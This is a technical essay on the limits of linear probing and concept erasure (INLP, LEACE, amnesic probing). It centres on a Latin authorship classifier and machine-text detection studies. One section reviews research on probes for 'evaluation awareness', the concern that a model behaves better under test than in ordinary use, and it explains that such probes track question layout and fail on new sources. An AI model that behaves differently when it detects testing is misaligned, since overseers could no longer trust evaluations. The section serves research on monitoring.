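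Every method, including two simple word-count baselines, did better on novels it had partly seen, so some of what the methods picked up was specific to the novel. On withheld novels, the two largest models still scored about 2.5 times chance on genre (roughly 50 per cent, with five genres) and 6.5 times chance on authorship (roughly 24 per cent, with 27 authors). No author appears twice in the genre collection, so the genre result is also a leave-one-author-out test. But it rests on only five novels, and the collection covers 1726 to 2003, so some of what the models recognised as genre may be the novel's period. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge this but don't consider it a flaw, because genres rise and fall with time.

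They also found that two models reached similar scores in different ways. Before any fine-tuning, they asked each model who had written each excerpt. Llama-3, with eight billion parameters, named the right author for 33 per cent of the excerpts in the authorship collection and 42 per cent in the genre collection. Flan-T5 XL named the right author for one excerpt in the first and four in the second. Llama-3 had evidently memorised many of the novels, particularly the famous ones, while Flan-T5 XL had to learn the authors' styles from the fine-tuning data. Llama-3 lost some of what it had memorised during fine-tuning. Its accuracy on Dickens fell from 88 to 44 per cent, and it had already identified all but one of the 134 Dickens excerpts it still got right.

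Identifying genre depended less on memory. Given a list of the five genres, the untuned Flan-T5 XL chose the right one for 44 per cent of excerpts, although it could name hardly any of their authors. Llama-3 chose correctly for 57 per cent. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on withheld novels by 14 percentage points for Flan-T5 XL and by less than four for Llama-3.

This matters for the Latin classifier because it was pretrained on a large body of Latin. If that included Boccaccio's or Dante's works, the network might recognise them even when they were withheld from fine-tuning and from the probe. Grouped splits can't prevent this. One could check for it by comparing results on famous and obscure texts, as Hicke and Mimno did by correlating accuracy with the length of each author's Wikipedia page.

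They also altered the test sentences to see which features mattered. Removing punctuation and capital letters slightly lowered the models' accuracy in identifying authors but made little or no difference for genre. In the Latin corpus, punctuation mostly identifies the editor, so a fall in accuracy after removing it would suggest that the classifier had learned to recognize editions.

### New sources and fixed thresholds

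Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, examined the task of telling machine-written Russian text from human writing. The label coincided completely with the source, because no source supplied both kinds of text. The collection has 1,079 machine-written documents from four model services and 803 human ones from publications and archives that predate 2022. Kirichenko's main classifier is a logistic regression on 22 measurable features of style and format, not a probe on a network's vectors, but the problem he describes applies equally to probes.

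He also fitted a classifier whose only input was the source's name, and tested it on 18 splits that each held out a whole group, such as a source, topic or genre. In five splits AUROC was undefined because all the test documents had the same label. Over the other 13, the source-only classifier had a median AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.997 for the 22 features. But its median false-positive rate, the share of human documents it called machine-written, was also 1.0.

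The two figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the false-positive rate depends on which scores fall above a fixed threshold, here 0.5. This example uses invented scores for a classifier trained on text from both model services but none from the human platform.

| Test documents | Source seen in training | Score for "machine" | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
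| Machine, service A | yes | 0.98 | machine |
| Machine, service B | yes | 0.97 | machine |
| Human, new platform | no | 0.57 | machine |

Every machine document scores higher than every human one, so the AUROC is 1. Every human document also scores above 0.5, so the false-positive rate is 1. The new platform has no learned weight, so its score comes only from the constant, which favours "machine" because most of the training documents are machine-written (57 per cent in the Russian collection). If the machine documents also came from a new service, all the scores would be equal and the AUROC would be 0.5, the lowest value in Kirichenko's range. A threshold of 0.9 would classify everything in the table correctly, but nobody could know that without labelled documents from the new platform.

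The Latin probe would show the same effect in the opposite direction, because its default answer is "literary". It might rank an unfamiliar collection of letters above every treatise and still label them all literary. A transfer test should therefore report AUROC, accuracy at the original threshold and the errors on each genre. If only the ranking transfers, the vectors may contain a general signal for genre, but the probe needs a new threshold before it can label new texts.

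A source-only baseline would not help in judging the Latin probe, because the source defines the genre label and the baseline would be 100 per cent accurate on any random split. In the Russian study, a classifier given only the genre had a median AUROC of 0.67, while one given only four features of format, and no information about wording, reached 0.98. The 22 features together did worst when Kirichenko withheld search-engine marketing text, the only genre in which the collection has both human and machine documents. AUROC was still 0.943, but the classifier labelled 31 per cent of the human documents machine-written, against a median of 4 per cent over all 18 splits. This suggests that differences in genre made the other tests easier.

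His results also show how much can depend on how the texts are prepared. Removing the bold markers from one machine-written document left its full text identical but changed which lines the software treated as headings, and so changed the features it computed. All six classifiers that he could apply to the document then switched from "machine" to "human".

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about a similar task. They took the last token's vector at each layer of a frozen language model, Llama-3-8B, reduced it to 100 numbers, fitted a linear probe at each layer and averaged the probes' scores. They used four benchmarks, each divided into four subsets by domain, language, text-generating model or writing task. They fitted the probes on one subset and tested them on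 the other three subsets of the same benchmark. The average AUROC for each target subset ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for the probes and from 0.64 to 0.97 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The probes beat RoBERTa and three other trained detectors on all 16 targets.

The main difference is in the composition of the data. Each subset in Quaremba and colleagues' study has equal numbers of human and machine texts, so knowing that a text is a Reddit post or is in Chinese doesn't help predict whether a human or a machine wrote it, and learning the domain would not help a probe in training. In the Russian collection, the source alone is enough to tell.

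They argue that a probe relying on artefacts of a dataset would fail on a new domain. This is right for artefacts that differ between domains, but the subsets of a benchmark have much in common, including who collected and cleaned the texts, and any trace of that process would transfer along with the real signal. A stricter test would train on one benchmark and test on another. Scores might well be lower, because the directions the probes found were closely aligned within a benchmark but only moderately aligned between benchmarks.

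Quaremba and colleagues also report only AUROC, which measures ranking, so a probe could get a perfect score while labelling every human text machine-written. They say that their results don't establish a universal direction for machine-written text, and that the vectors contain many possible confounders.

In the Latin corpus, the balanced design would require each author to contribute equal amounts of letters and literary works. Keeping only Dante and Boccaccio, with all their letters and as many literary passages from each author as he has letter passages, would leave about 230 passages from the probing set, half of them letters.

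### Being tested, or looking like a test

Researchers who study whether language models can tell that they are being tested have met the same difficulty. Test results would be misleading if a model behaved better under test than in ordinary use, so several groups have used probes to look for a signal of this "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed a probe direction as the difference between the average vectors in testing and deployment contexts. This gave 480 probes, one for each of six training datasets at each of 80 layers, and the researchers kept the best layer for each dataset. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

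None of those baselines would reveal a probe that responds to the layout of a question. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for this by varying purpose and layout separately. Test questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four answer options, while ordinary requests are free-form. She collected prompts of both kinds, matched them for length, and added the two missing combinations. She had a language model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions to get ordinary requests in a test layout. She used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue dataset for testing reasoning, as test material in free form.

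She fitted one probe in the usual way, on vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests. She fitted a second on all four kinds of prompt, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as "evaluation" at one of the later layers. Results at other layers were similar.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe fitted on all four kinds |
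|---|---|---|
| Test questions, test layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material, free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, test layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions depended almost entirely on layout. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic tone while leaving them free-form had almost no effect, so the probe was detecting the template, not formality. Devbunova concludes that evaluation context can be decoded once layout and label are separated in training.

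The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. All the user requests, in both layouts, come from ShareGPT, a single collection of conversations. The second probe could therefore succeed by distinguishing ShareGPT text from everything else, and its test prompts would not reveal this because they came from the same sources as its training prompts. Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which were written to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. She concludes that such probes are not general safety monitors, but the result is also a failed transfer test for a probe that supposedly detects evaluation.

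Her study covers only one model, and it bears most directly on probes that contrast benchmark questions with chat messages. The 2025 study also used paired prompts. In its published example, the two versions differ only in the letter of the answer, so layout could not separate them. This pairing removes one confounder but doesn't guarantee that the direction will work elsewhere. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared how well ten probes predicted, on four benchmarks, whether a model would emit a particular marker. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. One of the four reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, which would have looked like strong evidence if it had been the only score reported. The best of the ten probes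 had a median of 0.661.

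## Properties that are encoded but not needed

Even if a genre probe stays accurate on new works, authors and editions, and so clearly detects genre rather than an editor's punctuation, the classifier may not need genre. Ravichander and colleagues tested this possibility by training networks on data in which a property could not help, then probing the networks for that property.

### Training data in which tense never varies

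The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers started with the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of mixed-tense pairs. They repeated this with singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and singular objects (43,178 pairs).

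They then froze each network and probed its sentence vectors on a separate set of sentences, half in each tense. No verb appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. It was a small nonlinear network, and a linear one might have scored lower. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on the network that averages the vectors computed for a sentence's words.

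| Property | Network trained on mixed data | Network trained with the property fixed | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 50 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 50 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 50 |

Across four network designs and all three properties, fixing the property lowered the probe's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points and never by more than 2.6. On test pairs that were all in the past tense, the network trained only on the past tense was right 65.1 per cent of the time and the one trained on mixed tenses 63.5 per cent, so training on one tense did not lower accuracy on these pairs. A program assigned the tenses, and its labels agreed with those of the probing set for only about 89 per cent of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense data.

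The networks had started from pretrained word vectors, which already contain much grammatical information. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead and let the inference task adjust them, the probe's score fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent for tense, from 76.5 to 67.7 for subjects, and from 72.3 to 63.9 for objects. Pretraining therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the probe's lead over the base rate for tense.

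The remaining third did not depend on whether the task required tense either. With random starting vectors, the probe scored 63.8 per cent on the network trained on mixed tenses and 63.1 per cent on the one trained only on the past tense. The second network had no pretraining and no use for tense, yet the probe still beat the base rate by 13 points. The probe probably detected tense partly from other words in the sentence, since even random word vectors preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

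In a similar experiment on the Latin corpus, a researcher could fine-tune the classifier on literary works alone, to tell Dante, Boccaccio, Benvenuto and Pietro apart, and then probe it for genre on both letters and literary works. Genre can't help a classifier that sees only one genre in training. If the probe still scored about 97.9 per cent, that score would not be evidence that training on author labels had made the network encode genre. All the probed passages would have to be new to the classifier, because otherwise the probe could separate the genres by detecting which passages had been used in fine-tuning.

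### A letter inserted at random

Real sentences leave some doubt about what a task requires, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task with a known rule. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the premise implies the hypothesis exactly when both begin with the same letter. They then inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in some of the strings, following four schemes. For each scheme, they trained a network on 20,000 pairs and probed it for whether a string contained a c. In the probe's own data, c was distributed at random under every scheme, with a base rate of 50.2 per cent.

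| Scheme | Strings that contain a c | Relation of c to the answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of premises and hypotheses | none | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | premises that begin with a | none | 93.6 |
| Partial | premises and hypotheses that begin with a | explains part of it | 91.1 |
| Full | both strings, whenever the answer is "implied" | explains all of it | 100.0 |

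All four networks got every pair in the development set right, so none of them lost accuracy by encoding c. In the noise scheme the letter has nothing to do with the answer, but the probe detected it nine times out of ten. The scores also don't rank the schemes by how useful c was. The probe did slightly better when c was irrelevant to the answer but marked a particular kind of premise (93.6) than when it explained part of the answer (91.1). The probe scored perfectly only under the full scheme, and even there the network could have relied on the first letters alone.

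The partial and full schemes are the closer comparison for the Latin probe, because genre helps predict the author in the merged corpus. These results suggest that a probe might score in the nineties whether or not the property helps with the classifier's task.

### Why unneeded properties stay in the vectors

Pretraining is the most obvious source of such properties. Distinguishing letters from commentaries helps a network predict missing words in Latin, because different words are likely in each. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the classifier can inherit this distinction without needing it.

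Fine-tuning also has little reason to remove what pretraining put there. The loss L that it minimises is −ln(probability given to the true author), and with a linear output layer the change in the document vector h that affects the loss fastest is given by the gradient

∂L/∂h = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) u_k

p_k is the probability given to author k, y_k is 1 for the true author and 0 for the others, and u_k is the list of output weights for author k. The factors (p_k − y_k) always add up to zero, so the gradient is a combination of differences between the authors' weight lists. With five authors, at most four of these differences are independent, so in a vector of 768 numbers the gradient is zero along at least 764 independent directions at any given step. The vector can still change along those directions as a side effect of training on other texts, because all the texts share the same network weights.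 The gradient shrinks as the classifier grows confident in the correct author, since p_k then approaches y_k for every author.

Fine-tuning a language model to lose an ability can leave the related information in its internal vectors. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models pretrained on stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned in three different ways to make them lose the ability to model stories with a twist. The models got worse at predicting these stories. But at the lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes to the weights, none of the three methods removed a meaningful amount of information about the type of story from the internal vectors. This trend was weaker at the higher rate.

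Unneeded properties don't always survive fine-tuning intact. According to *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), fine-tuning distorts features the task does not need, which makes it harder to recognise texts unlike the training data. Its main experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa for five epochs, as Setzu and colleagues did. However, a feature can remain decodable even when distorted.

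Large vectors also have room for information that the task doesn't need. Four dimensions are enough to tell five authors apart, which leaves most of the vector free. In the task with the letter c, Ravichander and colleagues varied their networks' hidden layers from 10 to 600 units. Task accuracy stayed the same, but the probe found c less reliably in the smaller networks. The researchers suggest that a network with little capacity may drop irrelevant information to make room for what the task requires.

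A property the classifier does not need may be correlated with one it does need, as genre is with authorship in the merged Latin corpus. Training the classifier to identify authors will then make genre easier to decode, even if style alone would be enough to identify every author.

In this situation, a classifier may use a property that it doesn't need. Kumar and colleagues show that probes tend to give weight to any feature correlated with their target, and they point out that the same holds for any classification task, including the main classifier's own. An authorship classifier that could have relied on style alone may therefore also give genre some weight, because using both signals separates the training passages by a wider margin. The experiment with tense avoids this problem because tense never varies in training, so it can't be correlated with the labels.

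### Language models that misread what they represent

*Represented but misread*, a study from November 2026, shows how much a probe's results can differ from a model's output. It tested whether six language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters could tell German texts by humans from texts by AI systems. It tested each model both as pretrained and after post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. The human texts were short chat messages by students, newspaper segments by a local journalist, and textbook summaries, and each corpus also had AI-written counterparts.

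The study reports its scores as d′ (d-prime), a measure from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

z converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If human and AI texts receive normally distributed scores with the same spread, d′ is the difference between their average scores in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the scores don't distinguish the groups, and a negative d′ means they tend to rank the groups in the wrong order. The median d′ values for the probes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996.

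| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 300 | 103 | 238 |
| Linear probe, median d′ | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Word-frequency classifier | d′ 1.73 | AUROC at least 0.99 | AUROC at least 0.99 |
| Post-trained models' own answers, median d′ | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes were logistic regressions on the vector at the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the network. All texts derived from one human original stayed on the same side of each split. The study caps d′ according to the size of the smaller group, and the probes were practically perfect on the textbook summaries, where the cap is 3.73. Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the information lies mostly in ordinary vocabulary and style.

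The models' own answers hardly reflected any of this. The last row of the table is the median over the six post-trained models, which were asked in a plain prompt whether a human or an AI had written the text. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so a general bias towards one answer doesn't affect it. This matters because many models gave nearly every text the same answer. Several models gave AI texts a lower score for "AI" than human texts, which a bias towards "human" alone wouldn't explain. Qwen3, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments after post-training.

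The clues also differed between corpora. For the Gemma models, probes fitted on newspaper text had a median d′ of −0.46 on the chat messages. One reason may be formality, since the AI texts were less formal than the human ones in the chats and newspaper segments but more formal in the textbook summaries. After post-training, most of the models treated long words, nouns and adjectives in the chats as signs of AI writing, although these were more typical of the students.

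The study's authorship texts can't be shared, but it repeated the comparison on a public set of 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every pretrained model. One of these models, Apertus, answered worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, Apertus answered perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest value possible. Its probe score was the same before and after.

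Language models may therefore judge badly even when they encode the information they need, and a probe can't show whether they will judge well. One reason may be that they weren't trained to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A search of the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune the language model OLMo 2 found no requests to do this, but 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true. The search matched fixed patterns, so it could have missed some requests.

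These results don't transfer directly to an authorship classifier like the Latin one, because its output layer was trained on author labels and therefore on the question it answers. The probed properties also differ, since the German probes looked for the correct answer to the question put to the model, whereas genre is only correlated with the Latin classifier's answer. The study shows that decodable information can go unused, but it gives no reason to think that a fine-tuned classifier doesn't use genre.

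The last experiment in the study suggests, if anything, the opposite. The researcher fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts labelled as human or AI. On the newspaper segments, the d′ of its answers was 2.18, compared with −0.06 for a model trained on random labels. Probes found about as much authorship information in the fine-tuned models as in the pretrained one, so a modest number of labels had taught the model to use information it already represented. But on the chat messages the d′ fell to −0.58, because the model applied clues it had learned from news to texts where they were misleading. Training on author labels could similarly teach a classifier to use genre, which would help within the corpus but mislead it on a commentary by someone known only for letters.

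### What a negative result can exclude

Probing may be more useful for showing that a classifier doesn't use a property than for showing that it does. Ravichander and colleagues write that "a negative result here can be more meaningful than a positive one". A simple mathematical argument supports this when the output layer is linear, because the layer can use only weighted sums of the numbers in the document vector. If no weighted sum helps predict genre, genre shouldn't be able to influence the author scores.

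To make this precise, *LEACE* (2023) defines a condition called linear guardedness. Vectors linearly guard a property if no linear predictor does better at predicting it than the best constant guess, under any convex measure of error, such as the one logistic regression minimises. As He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain, a property with two values meets this condition exactly when the average vector is the same for both. Let m_letter and m_literary be the average vectors of the two genres. The average score for author k then differs between the genres by

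u_k · (m_letter − m_literary)

which is zero for every author if the averages are equal. Whatever the output weights are, letters as a group get the same average score for each author as literary works do.

The argument holds only for the vector that the output weights multiply. A probe on an earlier vector can miss a property that later layers, or a nonlinear step just before the output weights, make linearly decodable. The Latin network may contain such a step, in which case a researcher would have to probe the vector after it.

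Accuracy close to the base rate doesn't establish that the averages are equal. Suppose 14.3 per cent of passages are letters, as the word counts suggest for the Latin corpus, and that the two genres' averages differ by one standard deviation along some direction, with normally distributed values. The most accurate probe along that direction would classify almost every passage as literary and be right 86.2 per cent of the time, only 0.5 points above the base rate. Its AUROC would be 0.76, which clearly shows a difference. AUROC or the probe's loss is therefore a better guide than accuracy. Even a small difference in averages can matter if the output weights are large in that direction.

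Equal averages also don't guarantee that the author labels are independent of genre, because the classifier picks the highest score. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows how the information can reappear when there are more than two labels. This example uses the paper's construction, with four texts and four authors, A to D. The scores are h₁ + h₂ for A, −h₁ + h₂ for B, −h₁ − h₂ for C and h₁ − h₂ for D.

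| Genre | h | A | B | C | D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | A |
| literary | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | B |
| letter | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | C |
| literary | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | D |

Each genre's average vector is (0, 0), and the average score for each author is zero on both letters and literary works. Logistic regression would therefore give every text a probability of one half of being a letter. But the classifier names A or C for every letter and B or D for every literary work, so the label determines the genre.

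For classifiers with only two labels, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the label can't leak the property in this way if no probe with a two-valued output can detect it. This is a stricter requirement than equal averages. For example, if three letters score −1 and one scores 3, while three literary works score 1 and one scores −3, both groups average zero. But a cut-off at zero puts three-quarters of the letters on one side and three-quarters of the literary works on the other. To rule out an effect on the labels, a researcher therefore has to check that no cut-off on any weighted sum separates the genres, which is much harder than fitting one logistic regression.

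An overall null result can also hide differences within each author. For example, a classifier might represent each text as a single number h and predict author X if h is above 4 and author Y otherwise.

| | Letters | Literary works |
|---|---|---|
| Author X | 80 texts, h = 5 | 20 texts, h = 8 |
| Author Y | 20 texts, h = 0 | 80 texts, h = 3 |
| Average h | 4 | 4 |

The classifier always identifies the author correctly. A logistic regression would learn nothing about genre from h, because both genres average 4, although the author's name alone would predict genre correctly 80 per cent of the time. But for either author, literary works score 3 higher than letters. If a letter by Y with h = 2 were changed to a literary work and its score rose by 3, the classifier would attribute it to X, so it does use genre.

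He and colleagues prove that such cases follow from a general conflict. If a two-way label and a two-way property are associated, and the vectors still separate the labels linearly, the average vectors for the property's two values can't match both overall and within each label. They found the same pattern in vectors computed from chest X-rays. After they removed the overall difference between patients with and without a chest tube, a probe could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

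In the Latin corpus, the author's name alone predicts the genre about 95 per cent of the time, so a probe trained on all the authors together was very unlikely to find no trace of genre. To show that a classifier does not represent genre, a researcher has to probe each author's texts separately, but the corpus has too few letters by Dante and Boccaccio for this to work well.

Small samples also limit negative results. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) probed a language model for the path it did not choose in a simple symbolic world. In the decisive condition, the probe's accuracy was 52.1 per cent, against 50 for guessing (p = 0.18). His probes had passed tests on information known to be present, but he concluded only that the result constrains the tested instrument and population, not that the model lacks such representations. A null result for genre would need an uncertainty interval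 and a test of the same probe on a property that the vectors certainly contain, such as the author.

By these standards, the low scores that Setzu and colleagues report for word lengths and syllable patterns rule out very little, so a scholar can't tell from them what the model doesn't use. The base rates are missing, the researchers don't probe within authors, their classifier has five labels, and the vector they probed may not be the one that the output weights multiply.

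## Testing use by erasing the property or changing the text

To find out whether a classifier uses genre, a researcher has to change something and see whether the predicted author labels change. One way is to remove only genre from the document vectors and pass the altered vectors to the unchanged output layer. If the labels stay the same, the classifier did not need genre for these texts. If they change, it probably did, as long as the removal damaged nothing else. The other way is to change the texts, either by editing them or by choosing which ones the classifier learns from.

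### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a removal method that disables one probe after another:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property and call its list of weights w.
2. Subtract from every document vector the part that lies along w, so that h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered vectors and repeat, until no probe beats the base rate.

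After the second step, w·h′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives all texts the same score. The vectors for which w·h is zero form the probe's nullspace. One round is seldom enough, because several directions can each partly predict the property, so the method repeats the steps and is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If the property has two values, each round removes one of the vector's dimensions.

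In the following example, each text's vector has two entries, a + g and a, where a is 1 for author X and −1 for author Y, and g is 1 for a letter and −1 for a literary work. The main classifier predicts author X when the second entry is positive, so it does not use genre.

| Text | Author, genre | h | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | X, letter | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
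| K | Y, letter | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| L | X, literary | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| M | Y, literary | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first probe has the weights (1, −1) and separates the genres perfectly. Projecting them out turns both entries into a + g/2, so the second entry now depends on genre as well as author, when before it depended only on author. A new probe can still get three of the four genres right, so INLP runs a second round, which reduces both entries to zero. The classifier can no longer tell X from Y, and a researcher who saw only the fall in accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had been using genre.

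### LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. It aims for linear guardedness, which requires the property's two groups to have the same average vector or, equivalently, every number in the vector to have zero covariance with the property. Among all transformations that achieve this by multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector, LEACE moves the vectors the least, measured by average squared distance.

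In general the method has three steps. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the part that covaries with the property, and undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values this comes to

r(h) = h − d · (v·(h − μ)) / (v·d), with v = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Each text slides along the line that joins the two genre averages, and the distance depends on how much it looks like a letter once the correlations among the vector's numbers have been allowed for.

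In the example, d is (2, 0), v is (2, −2) and the formula reduces to r(h) = (h₂, h₂). This maps the letter and the literary work by X to the same point. The main classifier's scores do not change, which correctly shows that it does not use genre. If the output layer had scored the first entry instead, J's score would have dropped from 2 to 1 and L's would have risen from 0 to 1, showing that the classifier did use genre. LEACE moves the texts by an average squared distance of 1, compared with 3 for the two rounds of INLP.

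An intermediate method projects out only the direction between the two averages, which here would set the first entry to zero. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), this single projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes two related methods. RLACE optimises a projection of limited rank against a linear probe, while SPLINCE keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the vectors to preserve their covariance with the main label.

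LEACE's guarantee covers the texts used to compute d and Σ. He et al. point out that a probe refitted on the vectors from those texts scores at chance by construction, so the check is informative only on new texts.

The result also depends on whether the output layer stays frozen. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and tested a classifier that predicts the person's profession. With the classifier frozen, accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the altered vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but also widened the gap to 0.158. Refitting is fine for someone who wants a fairer classifier, but it doesn't test what the existing classifier uses.

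### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words. They took BERT's last-layer vector for each word, applied INLP until a linear probe for the property scored within one point of the base rate, and passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer. In the version reported below, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT got about 94 per cent of words right before any removal.

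Removing any directions from a vector may harm the classifier's performance, so a control removes the same number of directions chosen at random. If the random removal does as much harm as the targeted one, the experiment gives no evidence that the classifier uses the property.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
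| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that probes can decode but BERT does not use in this setting. Probes found them more than 80 per cent of the time, against base rates just under 60, yet removing them made word prediction very slightly better. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, however, removing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, slightly more than the random control did (57.3).

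Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task, reporting a rank correlation close to zero (p = 0.87). I would put less weight on this number than on the result for phrase boundaries. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to be around 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Also, the more directions were removed, from 22 up to 738, the more word prediction dropped, with no exceptions. If the properties are ranked instead by how much more the targeted removal hurt word prediction than the random one did, the correlation with probe accuracy is about 0.6. That is not significant either, but it hardly suggests that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated.

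A second control checked whether INLP removes other information along with the property. The researchers appended the correct label to the altered vector, as 32 extra numbers, and fine-tuned the prediction layer. Accuracy for coarse parts of speech recovered to 97.3 per cent, which they take to mean that the lost information was mostly the property itself. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8 per cent. This control overstates the recovery, since appending the label to intact vectors and fine-tuning also raised accuracy by three to four points.

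*LEACE* repeated the experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and a probe could still beat the base rate, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas the damage from LEACE was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although probes find parts of speech most easily in earlier layers. The results from LEACE, the better method, still support the broader claim that a network need not depend on a property at the layer where it is easiest to read, but they change which layer matters most.

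### Collateral damage and non-linear traces

Kumar and colleagues made the strongest case against this kind of test. They trained main classifiers only on examples in which the property had a single value, so the classifiers could not be using it. They then ran INLP on the vectors with the classifier frozen, which should not have affected accuracy. In their experiment on MultiNLI, where the property was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to the level of guessing for every degree of correlation between property and label except zero. On two collections of tweets it fell below 60 per cent. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that the classifiers used all these properties.

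Because a probe also gives weight to features correlated with the property, projecting out its direction removes some of the information the main task needs. Stopping INLP early does not avoid the problem. In one artificial text task, label and property agreed on 80 per cent of examples. At the round where the classifier's accuracy started to drop, changing the property in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal. The projection had mixed the property into the features the classifier relied on, as in the toy example, where the author score became a + g/2.

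Elazar and colleagues had already cautioned that their method removes only an approximation of the property and that causal readings need care. *LEACE* addresses this problem better because it doesn't depend on the direction one fitted probe finds, and it removes at most one dimension for a two-valued property. In the *LEACE* experiments, erasing parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that ignores correlations among the vector's numbers. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

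LEACE only partly addresses the objection because it removes whatever distinguishes the two groups' averages. If the groups differ in authorship as well as genre, it also removes some information about authorship.

Erasure can also leave traces of a property that a non-linear classifier can detect. After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy in distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0 per cent. A model's later layers are non-linear and can use such traces. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers after it scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

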